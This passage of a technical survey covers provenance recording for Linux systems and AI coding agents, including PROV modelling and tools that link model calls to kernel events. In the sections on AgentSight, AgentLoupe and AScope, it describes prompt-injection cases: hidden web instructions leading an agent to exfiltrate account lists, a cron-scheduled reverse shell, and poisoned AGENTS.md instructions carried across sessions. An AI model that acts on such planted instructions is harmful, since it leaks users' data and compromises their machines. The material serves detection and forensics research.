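The order of events was unreliable too. Each processor core has its own clock, and the clocks can differ by a hundred nanoseconds or more. A new process may also start work on one core before the recorder has logged its creation on another, so the log contains actions by a process whose creation appears only later.

Kimm and colleagues built Improv, an extension of eAudit, to repair these faults while the machine is running. At every system call, an eBPF program computes a 64-bit identifier for the file, pipe or socket from kernel data such as the inode number, the device and a generation count. Duplicating a descriptor or renaming a file doesn't change the identifier, and both ends of a pipe share it. If the path is missing, Improv looks up the descriptor in /proc and caches the result. It looks up unknown processes the same way. If a process has already exited, Improv adds a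 placeholder node to keep the graph connected.

Improv orders events by giving each one the next number from a counter shared by all cores. The processor reads and increases the counter in one indivisible step, so no two events get the same number. When a process starts another, Improv waits for the parent's record before it adds the child to the graph. The numbers give the order in which the eBPF programs ran, but when two system calls overlap, the data may have moved in either order. Georget's group addressed that problem in *Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory* (2017).

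Improv resolved nearly every gap in its own benchmarks, which were a file search, a web server and the Redis database. Without Improv, eAudit left 182 of 290 processes unidentified, mostly because they were already running when logging began, and put about 2.2 million of 62.7 million events out of order. With Improv, the only gaps left were five short-lived objects among the 376,000 in the file search. Improv raised the collector's processor time from 3.1% to 5.5% of the benchmark's, and the programs' slowdown from 16.6% to 17.4%.

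These results are counts of the identities Improv filled in, without an independent check that each was right. Improv needs the live state of the kernel, so an operator has to run it from the beginning, and it cannot repair an old log such as the DARPA dataset.

### Flows without contents

A record can include every flow and still omit what the files contained. eAudit logs every argument of a system call except the data that the program reads or writes. For event 9, its log would show that P0 wrote to config.yaml, when it did so and how many bytes it wrote, but not the old or new settings. Sekar and colleagues explain that recorders built to make computations reproducible have to preserve old file contents, which takes a lot of storage, but that security investigators can usually do without them.

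An operator therefore can't undo a session's changes from the graph alone. If P1 had overwritten an older summary.csv, the graph would show which process did it and when, but the operator would have to find the old figures in a backup or a repository.

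## The W3C PROV model and how it describes model calls and tools

Kernel recorders can represent the same operation in different ways, as with the renamed file in the ProvMark tests. A harness's log covers different things, such as prompts and tool calls. Programs can translate both kinds of record into PROV's common vocabulary, which CamFlow already uses for its graphs.

### Three types and eight relations

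*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the W3C Recommendation that defines the model, starts from three types. An Entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An Activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with Entities. An Agent bears some form of responsibility for an Activity, for the existence of an Entity, or for what another Agent does. People, organisations and running software can be Agents.

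The edit changes the text of config.yaml, so a record that treats the text as one of the file's "fixed aspects" needs two Entities, one for the file before the edit and one for the file after it, just as the recorders needed two versions.

PROV relations have past-tense names and point from effect to cause, the reverse of the data-flow edges in the example session. A program that mixes the two conventions will run some of its traces backward. In the table, a stands for an Activity, e for an Entity and ag for an Agent.

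| Relation | Meaning | In the example session |
|---|---|---|
| used(a, e) | a began to use e | P1 read data.csv |
| wasGeneratedBy(e, a) | a finished producing e, which did not exist before | P1 wrote summary.csv |
| wasInformedBy(a2, a1) | a2 used some unnamed Entity that a1 generated | P9 read the settings P0 had written |
| wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1) | e2 is a transformation or update of e1, or something built from it | summary.csv came from data.csv |
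| wasInvalidatedBy(e, a) | a began to destroy e or otherwise ended it | The edit ended the old config.yaml |
| wasAssociatedWith(a, ag) | ag had a role in a and some responsibility for it | The AI agent ran the script |
| wasAttributedTo(e, ag) | ag bears some responsibility for the existence of e | The AI agent produced summary.csv |
| actedOnBehalfOf(ag2, ag1) | ag2 acted for ag1, who keeps some responsibility | The AI agent acted for the user |

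In PROV, usage occurs when a process begins to read an input, and generation occurs when it finishes writing an output. Any input that a process began to read before it finished an output could therefore have affected that output. The trace condition for kernel events likewise compares a start time with an end time.

### Why "used, then generated" does not mean "derived from"

Moreau and Missier show that a chain of usage and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. In their example, an artist mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. For derivation, the thing used must also have had some influence on the thing generated. They leave open how to establish this influence, and treat derivation as determined "by unspecified means".

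The companion Recommendation turns the distinction into rules that a program can apply. Cheney, Missier and colleagues (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, include this inference for a derivation with a known Activity:

wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1) through a ⇒ used(a, e1) and wasGeneratedBy(e2, a)

PROV has no rule for the reverse inference. Making that inference anyway produces the false dependencies in a provenance graph, such as a path from W to a config.yaml when nothing in the file came from the page.

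Communication is easier to infer. If one Activity generated an Entity and another used it, a program may add wasInformedBy between them, but it may not chain these statements together. Suppose P0 writes clean.py, and P1 reads it and exits. Another program then writes notes.txt, which P0 reads. The other program informed P0, and P0 informed P1, but nothing in notes.txt can have reached P1, because P1 had already exited.

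Cheney and colleagues give no rule that makes derivation transitive in PROV either. Suppose the AI agent copies a licence notice from the page W into clean.py, and the column names in summary.csv come from clean.py. The script derives from the page and the summary derives from the script, but the summary contains nothing from the page. Wang and colleagues, however, define derivation as transitive in their 2026 survey of provenance for AI agents, so two programs could read the same pair of statements and disagree about whether summary.csv derives from W.

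### One turn in PROV notation

PROV-N is a human-readable text notation for PROV. The statements below describe the turn in which the AI agent runs clean.py. The Activities are ex:call, the model call, and ex:run, the tool run, which covers the launch of P1 and everything P1 does. The prefix "ex:" marks names made up for the example, and a dash stands for an omitted time.

```
entity(ex:prompt)
entity(ex:response)
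entity(ex:clean.py)
entity(ex:data.csv)
entity(ex:summary.csv)
entity(ex:output)
activity(ex:call)
activity(ex:run)
agent(ex:user,  [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(ex:coder, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

used(ex:call, ex:prompt, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:response, ex:call, -)
used(ex:run, ex:response, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:output, ex:run, -)

used(ex:run, ex:clean.py, -)
used(ex:run, ex:data.csv, -)
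wasGeneratedBy(ex:summary.csv, ex:run, -)

wasDerivedFrom(ex:summary.csv, ex:data.csv)

wasAssociatedWith(ex:call, ex:coder)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:run, ex:coder)
wasAttributedTo(ex:summary.csv, ex:coder)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:coder, ex:user, ex:run)
```

The harness can supply the statements about the prompt, the response and the printed output, but statements about P1's files need a recorder that observes P1. Stating that the summary was derived from the data requires a judgement, for instance by someone who has read the script and seen that it computes one from the other.

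The block has no wasInformedBy statement because a program can infer one from the fact that the model call generated the response and the tool run used it. Under the rules of Cheney and colleagues, the delegation in the last line implies that both Agents have an association with the Activity. The record therefore gives the user a share of responsibility for the run, even if the user never saw the command. PROV has no way to state how large that share is.

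PROV can also keep statements from different sources separate. A bundle is a named set of statements that is itself an Entity, so it can have an author and a creation time. An operator could put the harness's statements in one bundle and the kernel recorder's in another. However, the inference rules work on each bundle separately, so a program has to merge the two before it can apply the rules to the whole chain from the response to summary.csv.

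### Choices the standard leaves open

The block treats the whole context window as one Entity, ex:prompt. This is compact, but the record does not represent README.md, W or an earlier tool result as separate parts of the prompt. The alternative is to make the prompt a Collection, PROV's type for an Entity with members, and list each message and tool result with the hadMember relation.

The list gets long because a harness normally resends the earlier messages on every turn. If each turn adds two items, a session of 200 turns needs 2 + 4 + … + 400 = 40,200 membership statements. A recorder could instead describe each prompt as derived from the previous prompt and the new items, which takes about 600 statements. A query would then have to follow the chain back turn by turn, since PROV has no rule for inferring that a prompt derives from items earlier in the chain.

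Membership also doesn't count as influence in PROV. A trace that follows only influence relations would stop at the Collection and never reach W, so the provenance log should also record that the model call used each member. Neither encoding shows which members affected the response.

Published systems differ on whether the model is an Entity or an Agent. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), an extension of PROV for AI agents, represents the model as something each call uses, which makes it an Entity under PROV's typing rules. Wang and colleagues class the language model as an Agent, along with users, tools and sub-agents. A query for everything a particular model version contributed to would have to follow *used* in the first graph and *wasAssociatedWith* in the second.

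PROV allows a model to be recorded as both an Entity and an Agent. An Agent may also be an Entity or an Activity, but nothing can be both an Entity and an Activity. For tracing files, it is probably more useful to record the model version as an Entity and the running AI agent as a software Agent. An operator can then find every call that used a faulty version and trace responsibility from the AI agent to the user.

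In PROV, wasInvalidatedBy records a deletion. If P1 removed the temporary file tmp.csv, the statement would be wasInvalidatedBy(ex:tmp.csv, ex:run, -). The same relation applies to overwriting, since the edit to config.yaml ended the Entity that held the old text. To distinguish a deletion from an overwrite, a query has to check whether the Activity also generated a new version of the file.

Under the PROV rules, every Entity has an invalidation event, even if nobody knows when it happened or will happen, so a missing deletion record doesn't show whether a file still exists. Another rule requires every use of an Entity to come before its invalidation. On Linux, a process that has a file open can keep reading it after another process deletes its name. If a recorder invalidates the content as soon as the name disappears, its record could therefore break this rule. Recording the name and the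 content as separate Entities avoids this.

### PROV-AGENT and its capture in Flowcept

Souza and colleagues designed their PROV extension for scientific workflows in which an AI agent makes some of the decisions. AIAgent is a subclass of PROV's Agent. A tool execution (AgentTool) and a model call (AIModelInvocation) are Activities. Prompts, responses and scientific data are Entities, as are records of where a task ran and how much processor time it took. The model call uses the prompt and generates the response, which is attributed to the AI agent. A *wasInformedBy* relation runs from the tool execution to the model call.

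The team implemented these classes in Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A programmer marks each tool function with a decorator, a line that wraps a Python function in extra code. Whenever the function runs, this code records the arguments and return value. A second wrapper, around the object that calls the model, records the prompt, the response and the model's name and settings.

The decorator captures only the function's inputs and outputs, so it would miss P1's read of data.csv, as a harness's log does, unless the function also took or returned that file. Flowcept can also collect data from file systems and other sources, but someone has to set this up.

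The demonstration concerns a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data as the printer builds a part layer by layer. A physics model predicts the results of several control options for the coming layers, another routine scores them, and an AI agent that calls GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice becomes an input to the next layer's decision. The live link from the sensors to the simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one.

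They show five queries, which retrieve the full history of a decision, the options and reasoning for layer 2, the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, the later effects of a decision, and the origin and spread of erroneous data. They did not measure whether the answers were correct or how much the recording slowed the workflow.

The query for later effects follows *used* and *wasGeneratedBy* from layer to layer. Each decision takes the previous one as input, so the query reaches every later layer, even if the AI agent ignored the earlier choice each time. A print can have thousands of layers. This gives a useful list of layers to check, but it doesn't establish that the first decision affected them.

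### Relations that PROV lacks

The survey by Wang and colleagues separates these claims by proposing nine relations for runs of AI agents. Use, Generate and Derive come from PROV, although the survey makes Derive transitive. Depend-on, Trigger, Update and Invalidate are specialised versions of PROV relations. Support and Contradict are new, because PROV records how things came about and does not compare what they contain.

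| Relation | Nearest PROV relation | What it asserts | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | used | The harness supplied an item to a step | Log |
| Generate | wasGeneratedBy | A step produced an item | Log |
| Derive | wasDerivedFrom | One item's content is a transformation of another's | Comparison of contents, or the AI agent's own statement |
| Depend-on | used | Without the input, the step would have behaved differently | Reruns without the input, or tracking of data flow |
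| Trigger | wasInformedBy | Without the cause, the step would not have happened | Log if the harness started the step in response to an event; otherwise inference |
| Update | wasRevisionOf | A new version replaced the old one in the same location | Log if the store keeps versions; otherwise inference |
| Invalidate | wasInvalidatedBy | Nobody should rely on the item any longer, though its record remains | Judgement of contents and authority |
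| Support | None | One item gives a reason to accept a claim or take a step | Judgement of contents |
| Contradict | None | Two items cannot both be true | Judgement of contents |

Suppose page W was in the context window when the AI agent edited config.yaml. Use holds because the harness sent the page to the model. Depend-on holds only if the edit would have been different without the page. If the agent copied a setting from W, Derive also holds. But if the page was about a different program, it gave no good reason for the edit, so Support does not hold. An ordinary PROV graph would contain the Use edge in all these cases.

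The last column of the table is the most useful to an operator. A harness can log Use and Generate reliably, while Support always depends on someone's judgement or the AI agent's own claim. The survey therefore labels the origin of each edge as instrumented, inferred or declared. Without that label, a citation that the model made up would look the same in the graph as a file read that the harness recorded.

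The survey's specialised relation Invalidate can be confused with invalidation in PROV, which ends the Entity. In the survey's scheme, a new tool result can invalidate a remembered fact that stays in storage. If software exported both as wasInvalidatedBy, a search for deleted files would also return these remembered facts.

### A coding agent that records PROV, and a reconstruction from logs

Aryan and Ekaputra built a small coding agent that records PROV as it works (*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*). It stores the record in RDF, which expresses information as subject, relation and object. Prepared queries return explanations of why a run took the course it did, why a policy blocked a command, and what a change affected. For a blocked command, the record includes the reason and the policy's identifier, which ordinary PROV statements about completed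 work would omit.

The evaluation used one task, fixing failing tests in a small Python project. The agent ran in a deterministic mode, five times under each of three retry settings, and succeeded every time. Median solving times were between 4.2 and 5.5 seconds, and the median query took between 13 and 31 milliseconds. Aryan and Ekaputra left the accuracy of the explanations and their value to developers for later studies. The timings are also weak evidence about long sessions, because the largest reported graph had only 2,058 statements.

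Their graph uses PROV's terms in ways that another tool could misread. It links each action to the one before it with wasInformedBy, so that the order of actions doesn't depend on clocks. Under the PROV rules, that relation implies that the earlier action generated something the later one used. In their sample trace, a blocked shell command comes after a test run, so the graph records the command as informed by the tests. For this reason, Wang and colleagues chose not to include an edge for mere succession.

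The coding agent also links edited files to actions through the *used* relation, so a standard query for everything the session generated would miss these files, which are the ones an operator most wants to find. The published query pattern for finding the effects of a change matches any two actions that used the same file, regardless of which came first.

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a graph from an AI agent's log after the run, without instrumentation. The program first collects identifiers, file names and web addresses from each tool's response. When one of these appears in the arguments of a later call, the program adds an edge from the earlier result to that call. It then looks for weaker clues, such as shared values or column names, and stores these as candidates. A language model can propose changes to the graph, but the program rejects any that refer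 to nonexistent nodes or reverse the order of events. Exact matches, candidates and the language model's changes can still be told apart.

The team demonstrated AgentTrails on a physics calculation and on analyses of gene data. In the physics case, the graph showed how several separately computed quantities were used to compute one constant, which two later calculations reused. To test accuracy, the team marked 234 correct dependencies by hand in ten logs, but it had not completed the evaluation and gives no scores. It also has not tested AgentTrails on very long logs or large collections.

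This approach is practical for old sessions that nobody instrumented, but it is limited by what the log contains. In the example session, the command names clean.py, so AgentTrails could link the script to the run. The command's arguments don't name data.csv, so an exact match would miss P1's read of that file. The script's text does name data.csv, but that text belongs to the earlier call that wrote clean.py, and an edge to that call would record the data's use at the wrong step.

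### What a shared vocabulary adds

If a kernel recorder and several harnesses all export PROV, an operator can run the same query on every graph to find the files that a session generated. The coding agent by Aryan and Ekaputra shows that this works only if the exporters agree on what the relations mean as well as what they are called. A ProvMark-style test with a few known operations would reveal an exporter that records its edits as *used*.

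Translating a record into PROV does not restore events that the recorder missed. If the recorder lost event 11, the exported graph would still satisfy all the rules of Cheney and colleagues, because those rules check whether statements are consistent with one another, not whether any are missing. Translation also adds no precision, and it can lose detail that the record contained. An exporter that turns P0 into a single Activity and omits the times, which PROV makes optional, discards the order of P0's reads and writes.

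Joining two graphs also requires matching identifiers, because PROV treats two Entities as the same only if their identifiers are the same. A harness identifies config.yaml by its path, while a kernel recorder may use an inode number and a version, so a simple merge would produce two unconnected nodes for one file. PROV's *alternateOf* relation can link the two nodes as descriptions of the same thing, but a program must first find the match. Like membership, *alternateOf* does not count as influence, so a trace would also have to be set to follow it.

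## Linking a model call to the system activity it caused

If an operator discovers the next morning that report.html is wrong, they need two records to trace the error, and neither record refers to the other. The kernel's record leads from report.html back to event 9, the edit to config.yaml. The harness's log shows which model call requested the edit and what the prompt contained.

*Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues, 2009) rejects file names as a way to link provenance records from different layers. Even provenance systems that work at the same level had trouble agreeing on names, and many things in one layer have no name in another. A model call, for example, is neither a file nor a process, so a kernel graph has no node for it.

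### Programs that disclose their own provenance

The second version of PASS, which that paper describes, gives programs a library of six calls for supplying what the kernel cannot record. *pass_mkobj* creates a node for something that isn't a file, such as a browser session. *pass_read* returns a file's data, permanent identifier and current version. *pass_write* writes data along with records of where it came from, so nobody has to match the two later. The other three calls request a new version of an object, reopen an object after a restart, and force an object's provenance to disk.

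The team adapted *links*, a text-based web browser, to use this interface. When a user downloads a file, the browser saves it with records of the browsing session, the file's URL and the page the user was viewing. If the file is malware, PASS alone can find the other files it affected but not the website it came from. The browser's own records identify the website, but their connection to the file is lost once the user moves or renames it. With both layers, an investigator can follow one trace from a damaged file back to the website.

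A harness could use the same interface. It would create a node for each model call, write clean.py with a record pointing to the call that produced it, and record the next call as an input to P1. The kernel layer would then connect P1 to summary.csv, and later P9 to report.html, without the harness recording anything more. PROV-AGENT's decorators also disclose provenance, but there is no kernel graph to attach it to unless somebody sets one up.

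The overhead of PASS's second version ranged from about 1% to 23%. A kernel build took 15.6% longer, which is probably the source of the figure Bates and colleagues quoted for PASS. Adapting programs was the harder problem. In Firefox, the code that handles page loads is far from the code that writes files, and Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues found that connecting them required substantial re-engineering. Their Python wrappers recorded function calls but lost track of data that passed through built-in operators.

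A program may also disclose something false. In LPM, Bates and colleagues treat applications as untrusted and have the recorder check their integrity before it stores what they disclose. CamFlow uses the same Linux facility for this check, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021). The check can show that nobody has tampered with the harness, but it doesn't verify what the harness discloses, so an AI agent's own explanation of an edit is no more reliable after the harness passes it on.

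### Matching existing logs to system events

Many programs already log their important actions, which makes it possible to join the layers without changing the programs. Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, in *OmegaLog*, published in 2020, do this in three steps:

1. Before a program runs, OmegaLog analyses its binary to find the code that writes log messages. It extracts the fixed text of each message and the orders in which messages can appear.
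2. While the program runs, a kernel module intercepts each log message, adds the process number, thread number and time, and puts the message in the same log as the system events.
3. During an investigation, a parser matches the messages to the extracted text and attaches them to the right process in the provenance graph. The messages also show where one request ended and the next began, so the parser can split a long-running process into units of work.

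In one of the team's cases, a badly configured FTP server let users download a sensitive file. The system graph showed that the server had read the file, but not which of its many connections had received it. With the log messages attached, the graph identified the address and the user account.

The average overhead was 4%. Of 79 long-running applications the team surveyed, 64 wrote usable messages in their main loops. The other 15 were mostly programs with graphical interfaces.

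OmegaLog's analysis works only on programs compiled from C or C++, and it can fail when a program handles several requests asynchronously. It would therefore not work on a harness written in Python, and might not work on one that runs several tool calls at once. The second step is still a useful idea for AI agents, because a process ID and time that the kernel adds when a log message is written are better evidence than a file name matched afterward.

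### Capturing the model's traffic

Two newer monitors obtain the model's requests and responses without relying on the harness's log. One is AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the other.

Both rely on how programs encrypt their traffic. A harness usually passes the plain text of a request to a function in an encryption library such as OpenSSL, and gets the decrypted response from another function in the same library. An eBPF program can attach to these two functions and copy the text as it passes through, using a uprobe, which is a hook in an ordinary program or library instead of the kernel. The harness needs no changes, but the operator has to attach the uprobes to whichever library that harness uses.

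Both monitors also use eBPF to record system calls. AgentSight joins the two streams afterward, while AgentLoupe marks the system activity as it happens.

### Joining the streams afterward

AgentSight's matching program runs outside the kernel and uses three signals:

- **Process tree:** the event comes from the AI agent's process or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the event occurs within a short window after a model response, between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
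- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

For event 4, all three signals agree. The response contains the path clean.py, and P0 opens that path almost immediately. Event 5 is just as easy to link, because the response contains the command that starts P1.

Event 8, in which P1 writes summary.csv, is harder to link. If the script takes a minute to run, the write happens long after the time window has closed. Matching on arguments could link the write to the wrong turn, because summary.csv appears in the earlier response that contained the script's text but not in the response that ran the script. The process tree works better because P1's launch already matches a turn, and whatever P1 does later can inherit that match. Zheng and colleagues do not say how AgentSight decides when the signals disagree.

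The time window can also create false links. Suppose the AI agent had started a test server and left it running. The server's writes would fall within half a second of many later responses that did not cause them.

AgentSight would miss report.html because event 11 never reaches the matching program. To keep the volume of data manageable, AgentSight's filter in the kernel passes on only events from the AI agent and its descendants, and P9 is neither. Removing the filter would not be enough, because P9 runs hours after the last response and no response contains its command.

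Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead with Claude Code at 3.4% for exploring a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. In a separate test, a project's README file directed an AI agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model recognised the attack from those. The team did not report how many of the links between responses and events were correct.

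### Carrying an identifier through the kernel

AgentLoupe's eBPF program scans the start of each outgoing message for markers that OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats use. When it detects a new, independent prompt, it gives the sending thread a number called a chain identifier. This number serves as a label, a mark that the kernel copies from one object to another as data or control moves. (Much of the literature calls such a mark a "taint".) The copying follows a few rules:

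- A new process takes the label of its parent.
- When a labelled process writes a file, the file's inode takes the label.
- When a process opens or executes a labelled file, the process takes the label.
- When a labelled process connects or sends data through a socket, the socket takes the label, and a process that receives the data takes it from there.

AgentLoupe keeps the labels in eBPF maps, which are tables in kernel memory, so it doesn't have to modify the kernel.

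Suppose the user's request in the example gives P0 the label 41. The label passes from P0 to clean.py, then to P1 and summary.csv. It also passes from P0 to config.yaml. P0 then exits. That night P9 opens config.yaml, takes the label and passes it to report.html. None of these steps depends on the process tree or on how much time has passed.

Bao and colleagues tested two delayed effects of this kind. In one, an AI agent wrote a malicious script and an entry that made *cron*, the system's scheduler, run it every hour. When *cron* later ran the script, the script opened a connection that would give an attacker a shell on the machine. AgentLoupe linked the connection to the session that had written the script.

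The other test used AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that coding agents read when they start. In one session, an agent added an instruction to run a certain command in response to ordinary questions, and an agent in a later session followed it. AgentLoupe started a new chain for the later session's prompt, as it does for every independent prompt, but also recorded a link to the chain in which the file was written. The operator can therefore find the source of the instruction while the two sessions stay separate.

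A method based on the process tree would miss both effects, because the writer and the reader share no ancestor among the AI agent's processes. This follows from AgentSight's design, and the team lists a direct comparison on such cases as future work.

In the *cron* test, five model calls shared one chain, so a label on report.html would lead the operator to the user's request but not necessarily to the turn that edited config.yaml. The operator could find that turn by comparing the captured responses with P0's writes, as AgentSight does. The comparison is fairly reliable here because P0 makes the edit itself, right after the response that specifies it.

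### Errors in the labels

Labels can spread too far. After P9 opens config.yaml, everything it writes carries the label 41. If P9 were a nightly backup of the whole disk, every file in the backup could end up with the label.

AgentLoupe has several safeguards against this. A new prompt starts a new chain, an older label cannot replace a newer one, and a process in one session cannot take a label from another session. If P9 read files from two sessions, its label would show only one, and the operator would have to find the other by following the link that AgentLoupe records when it refuses a transfer. Operators can also exclude paths and make labels expire, but expiry is risky. In the sessions Khan and Kumar K S examined, a one-week expiry would have missed more than half of the reads that crossed from one session to another.

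AgentLoupe may also fail to label a file that a program changes through memory mapping, which is not among the system calls that Bao and colleagues list. The contents of an eBPF map disappear when the machine restarts unless a program saves and restores them, and the team does not describe doing this. A restart between the edit and P9's run could therefore break the chain.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels are false or missing, and that their evidence consists of case studies.

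They did measure the overhead, using Claude Code on three tasks with five runs each:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label copying | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from copying labels. The negative figure shows that differences of about one percent may be chance, especially since the model's response times vary between runs.

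An operator can also reach P9 without labels, because a whole-system provenance graph already contains the path config.yaml → P9 → report.html. Bao and colleagues point out that such a graph is too coarse at the other end, where the whole session is a single process. With a complete graph, the operator would need to match only P0's own actions, such as events 4, 5, 9 and 10, to turns. An ordinary forward trace would cover the rest. This would also preserve the path from data.csv to summary.csv, which labels cannot show because data.csv never had a label. But the operator would have to record the whole machine.

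### Searching the joined graph for attacks

A joined graph is also useful for deciding whether a session did something harmful. MAScope, a system for groups of cooperating AI agents, matches the agents' messages and tool calls to kernel events using synchronised timestamps and shared identifiers, such as process numbers and file paths. *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, by Wei, Shen and colleagues, illustrates it with a case in which one agent downloads a PDF, another uses it to update a database script, and a third runs the script, which sends a private key to an outside server. Each action looks routine on its own, but the graph connects the PDF to the stolen key.

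*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a version named AScope. AScope scores paths through the graph by how sensitive their data is and where the data goes, then has a language model judge the highest-scoring paths. The team built ten attack scenarios, each with about 2,000 log entries, and marked the malicious nodes and paths by hand.

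AScope found 55 of the 72 malicious nodes, with two false alarms, and 13 of the 23 attack paths, with three false alarms. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of targets found, were 85.3% for nodes and 66.7% for paths. AScope missed some paths because it merged those that met at a common node. When the same language model received the raw logs instead of the graph, the F1 score for nodes fell to 21.9%.

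The large drop is good evidence that the graph helps a language model find an attack, at least in scenarios the team designed. It is weaker evidence that the links are accurate, because the team did not score them separately. AScope could flag the right file but connect it to the wrong tool call.

AScope performed worse without kernel events. On 645 recorded runs that contained only the AI agents' messages and tool calls, AScope and an existing detector, AlignmentCheck, each caught 284 of 288 successful attacks. But AScope raised false alarms on 22.7% of the other runs, compared with 9.8% for AlignmentCheck.

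Building the graph took less than 20 milliseconds per scenario. The language models took 52 to 197 seconds, depending on the model, so this type of analysis is better suited to reviewing a session than to stopping an action in progress.

### Links recorded by the runtime

A harness that carries out an AI agent's actions itself does not need to infer which model call caused them. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that works this way. For each action, the runtime stores explicit links from the model call to the tool call, the permission decision, the operation and its outcome. It also records which stored items it put into each prompt, which ones it left out, and why.

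The runtime records what it is about to do before it contacts anything outside its own database. If the machine crashed during the push to R (event 10), the runtime would mark the outcome as unknown and would not automatically push again. A log written only after each action could have no entry for the push, even though R had changed.

In a test with 33 scripted tasks, every action the runtime had definitely performed had a matching audit record. The test covered only actions that went through the runtime. Zhang does not claim that the runtime records the whole machine, and notes that a program the AI agent has permission to run could call Git directly, with all the user's rights. In the example, Agent libOS would link a model call to the launch of P1. Like an ordinary harness's log, it would not record P9 or P1's file accesses.

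A kernel recorder could supply those missing events. To join the recorder's graph to its own links, the runtime would have to log the inode and version of every file it writes itself, and the process number of every program it launches. It would also need each program's start time, because Linux reuses process numbers. Alternatively, the runtime could disclose the model call's identifier directly to the recorder, as the adapted browser did with its sessions in PASS.

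## False dependencies in long-running processes

Suppose a process reads 200 files and then writes 50. The kernel correctly records 250 edges, but it cannot observe what the program does with the data in memory. Any of the 200 inputs could have affected any of the 50 outputs, so the graph implies 200 × 50 = 10,000 dependencies. If each output used only four inputs, 200 of these dependencies are real and 9,800 are false.

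Timing rules out only some false dependencies. If a process reads 200 files and writes one output after every four reads, the first output has four possible inputs, the second has eight and the last has 200. That makes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 5,100 possible dependencies. Versioned nodes like CamFlow's give the same total, because they record only the order of the reads and writes.

In the example session, P0 reads README.md, data.csv and W before it produces anything. It then writes clean.py, launches P1, writes the new config.yaml and pushes to R. Each of these four outputs counts as depending on all three inputs, which makes 12 dependencies. Suppose clean.py uses column names from data.csv and a function described on W, while README.md gives the new setting and the address of R. Then only four of the 12 are real.

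Short-lived processes rarely cause many false dependencies because they usually do one job, but browsers, mail programs and servers stay open for hours and do many. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu) describes a user who visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email linked to a malicious program, which the user downloaded and ran. The backward trace from that program had 354 edges and included 225 network connections made by Firefox. Choosing the connection closest in time to the download would have wrongly identified Google as the source, because Firefox passes file writes to a separate thread and other pages were loading in the meantime.

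### Splitting a process into units

BEEP (Lee et al., 2013) divides a process into smaller units. Lee et al. examined 94 long-running programs and found that all of them run a loop that waits for an event and then handles it. BEEP treats each iteration as a unit, so an output depends only on the inputs of its own unit and of any units linked to it.

BEEP works in three steps:

1. It runs the program on a few typical tasks and looks for outer loops that make input or output system calls.
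2. It looks for instructions that pass work between units through memory. In the Apache web server, for example, one thread puts each new connection in a queue and another thread takes it out.
3. It rewrites the program so that each unit boundary and each of these memory accesses triggers a special system call. The markers then appear in the audit log among the ordinary events.

The second step has to ignore some links. Apache also updates a shared log buffer after every request, and following that buffer would connect all the requests again. BEEP therefore excludes any instruction that accesses the same memory object in several units.

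To test BEEP, a volunteer used a laptop with the modified programs for 24 hours. Lee and colleagues then traced backward from 100 randomly chosen files. The average trace had 67 edges, compared with 786 from the ordinary audit log. This test compared only the sizes of the graphs, so it can't show whether BEEP lost any true links. The researchers also simulated a break-in in which the intruder edited .bash_history, a list of past commands that every new shell reads. The ordinary forward trace reached 348 processes and 512 files, while BEEP's reached four processes and one file. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

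*MPI*, a 2017 paper by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, describes a BEEP trace that stopped partway through a series of web pages because nobody had used Firefox's Back button during training. Their system, also called MPI, replaces training with annotations in the source code. A developer marks the data structure that represents a task (such as a browser tab or a file open in Vim), the variable that holds the current task, and any channel between tasks, such as Vim's clipboard. The compiler then adds the logging code. If a tab hands work to a background thread, the work keeps the tab's identifier.

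MPI lets developers annotate several kinds of task, so an investigator can choose the most useful unit. In a simulated data leak from an FTP server, BEEP's graph had 962 nodes because it made each command a unit. MPI's had 224 with one unit per connection and 78 with one per user. The difference in graph size was smaller across 13 attack cases. MPI created a quarter as many units as BEEP and ProTracer, a recorder built on BEEP's units, but its graphs had 92% as many nodes and 83% as many edges. MPI's main advantages over BEEP are that it logs less and doesn't depend on training.

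Annotating a program takes minutes to hours. Firefox, with about eight million lines of code, needed 36 annotations, which the compiler used to find 6,867 places to add logging. *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues) automates the annotation. In *TRACE*, Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues (2021) find the links between units by analysing which data structures threads share. They note that smaller units reduce false dependencies but generate more provenance data.

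### Weakening labels as they spread

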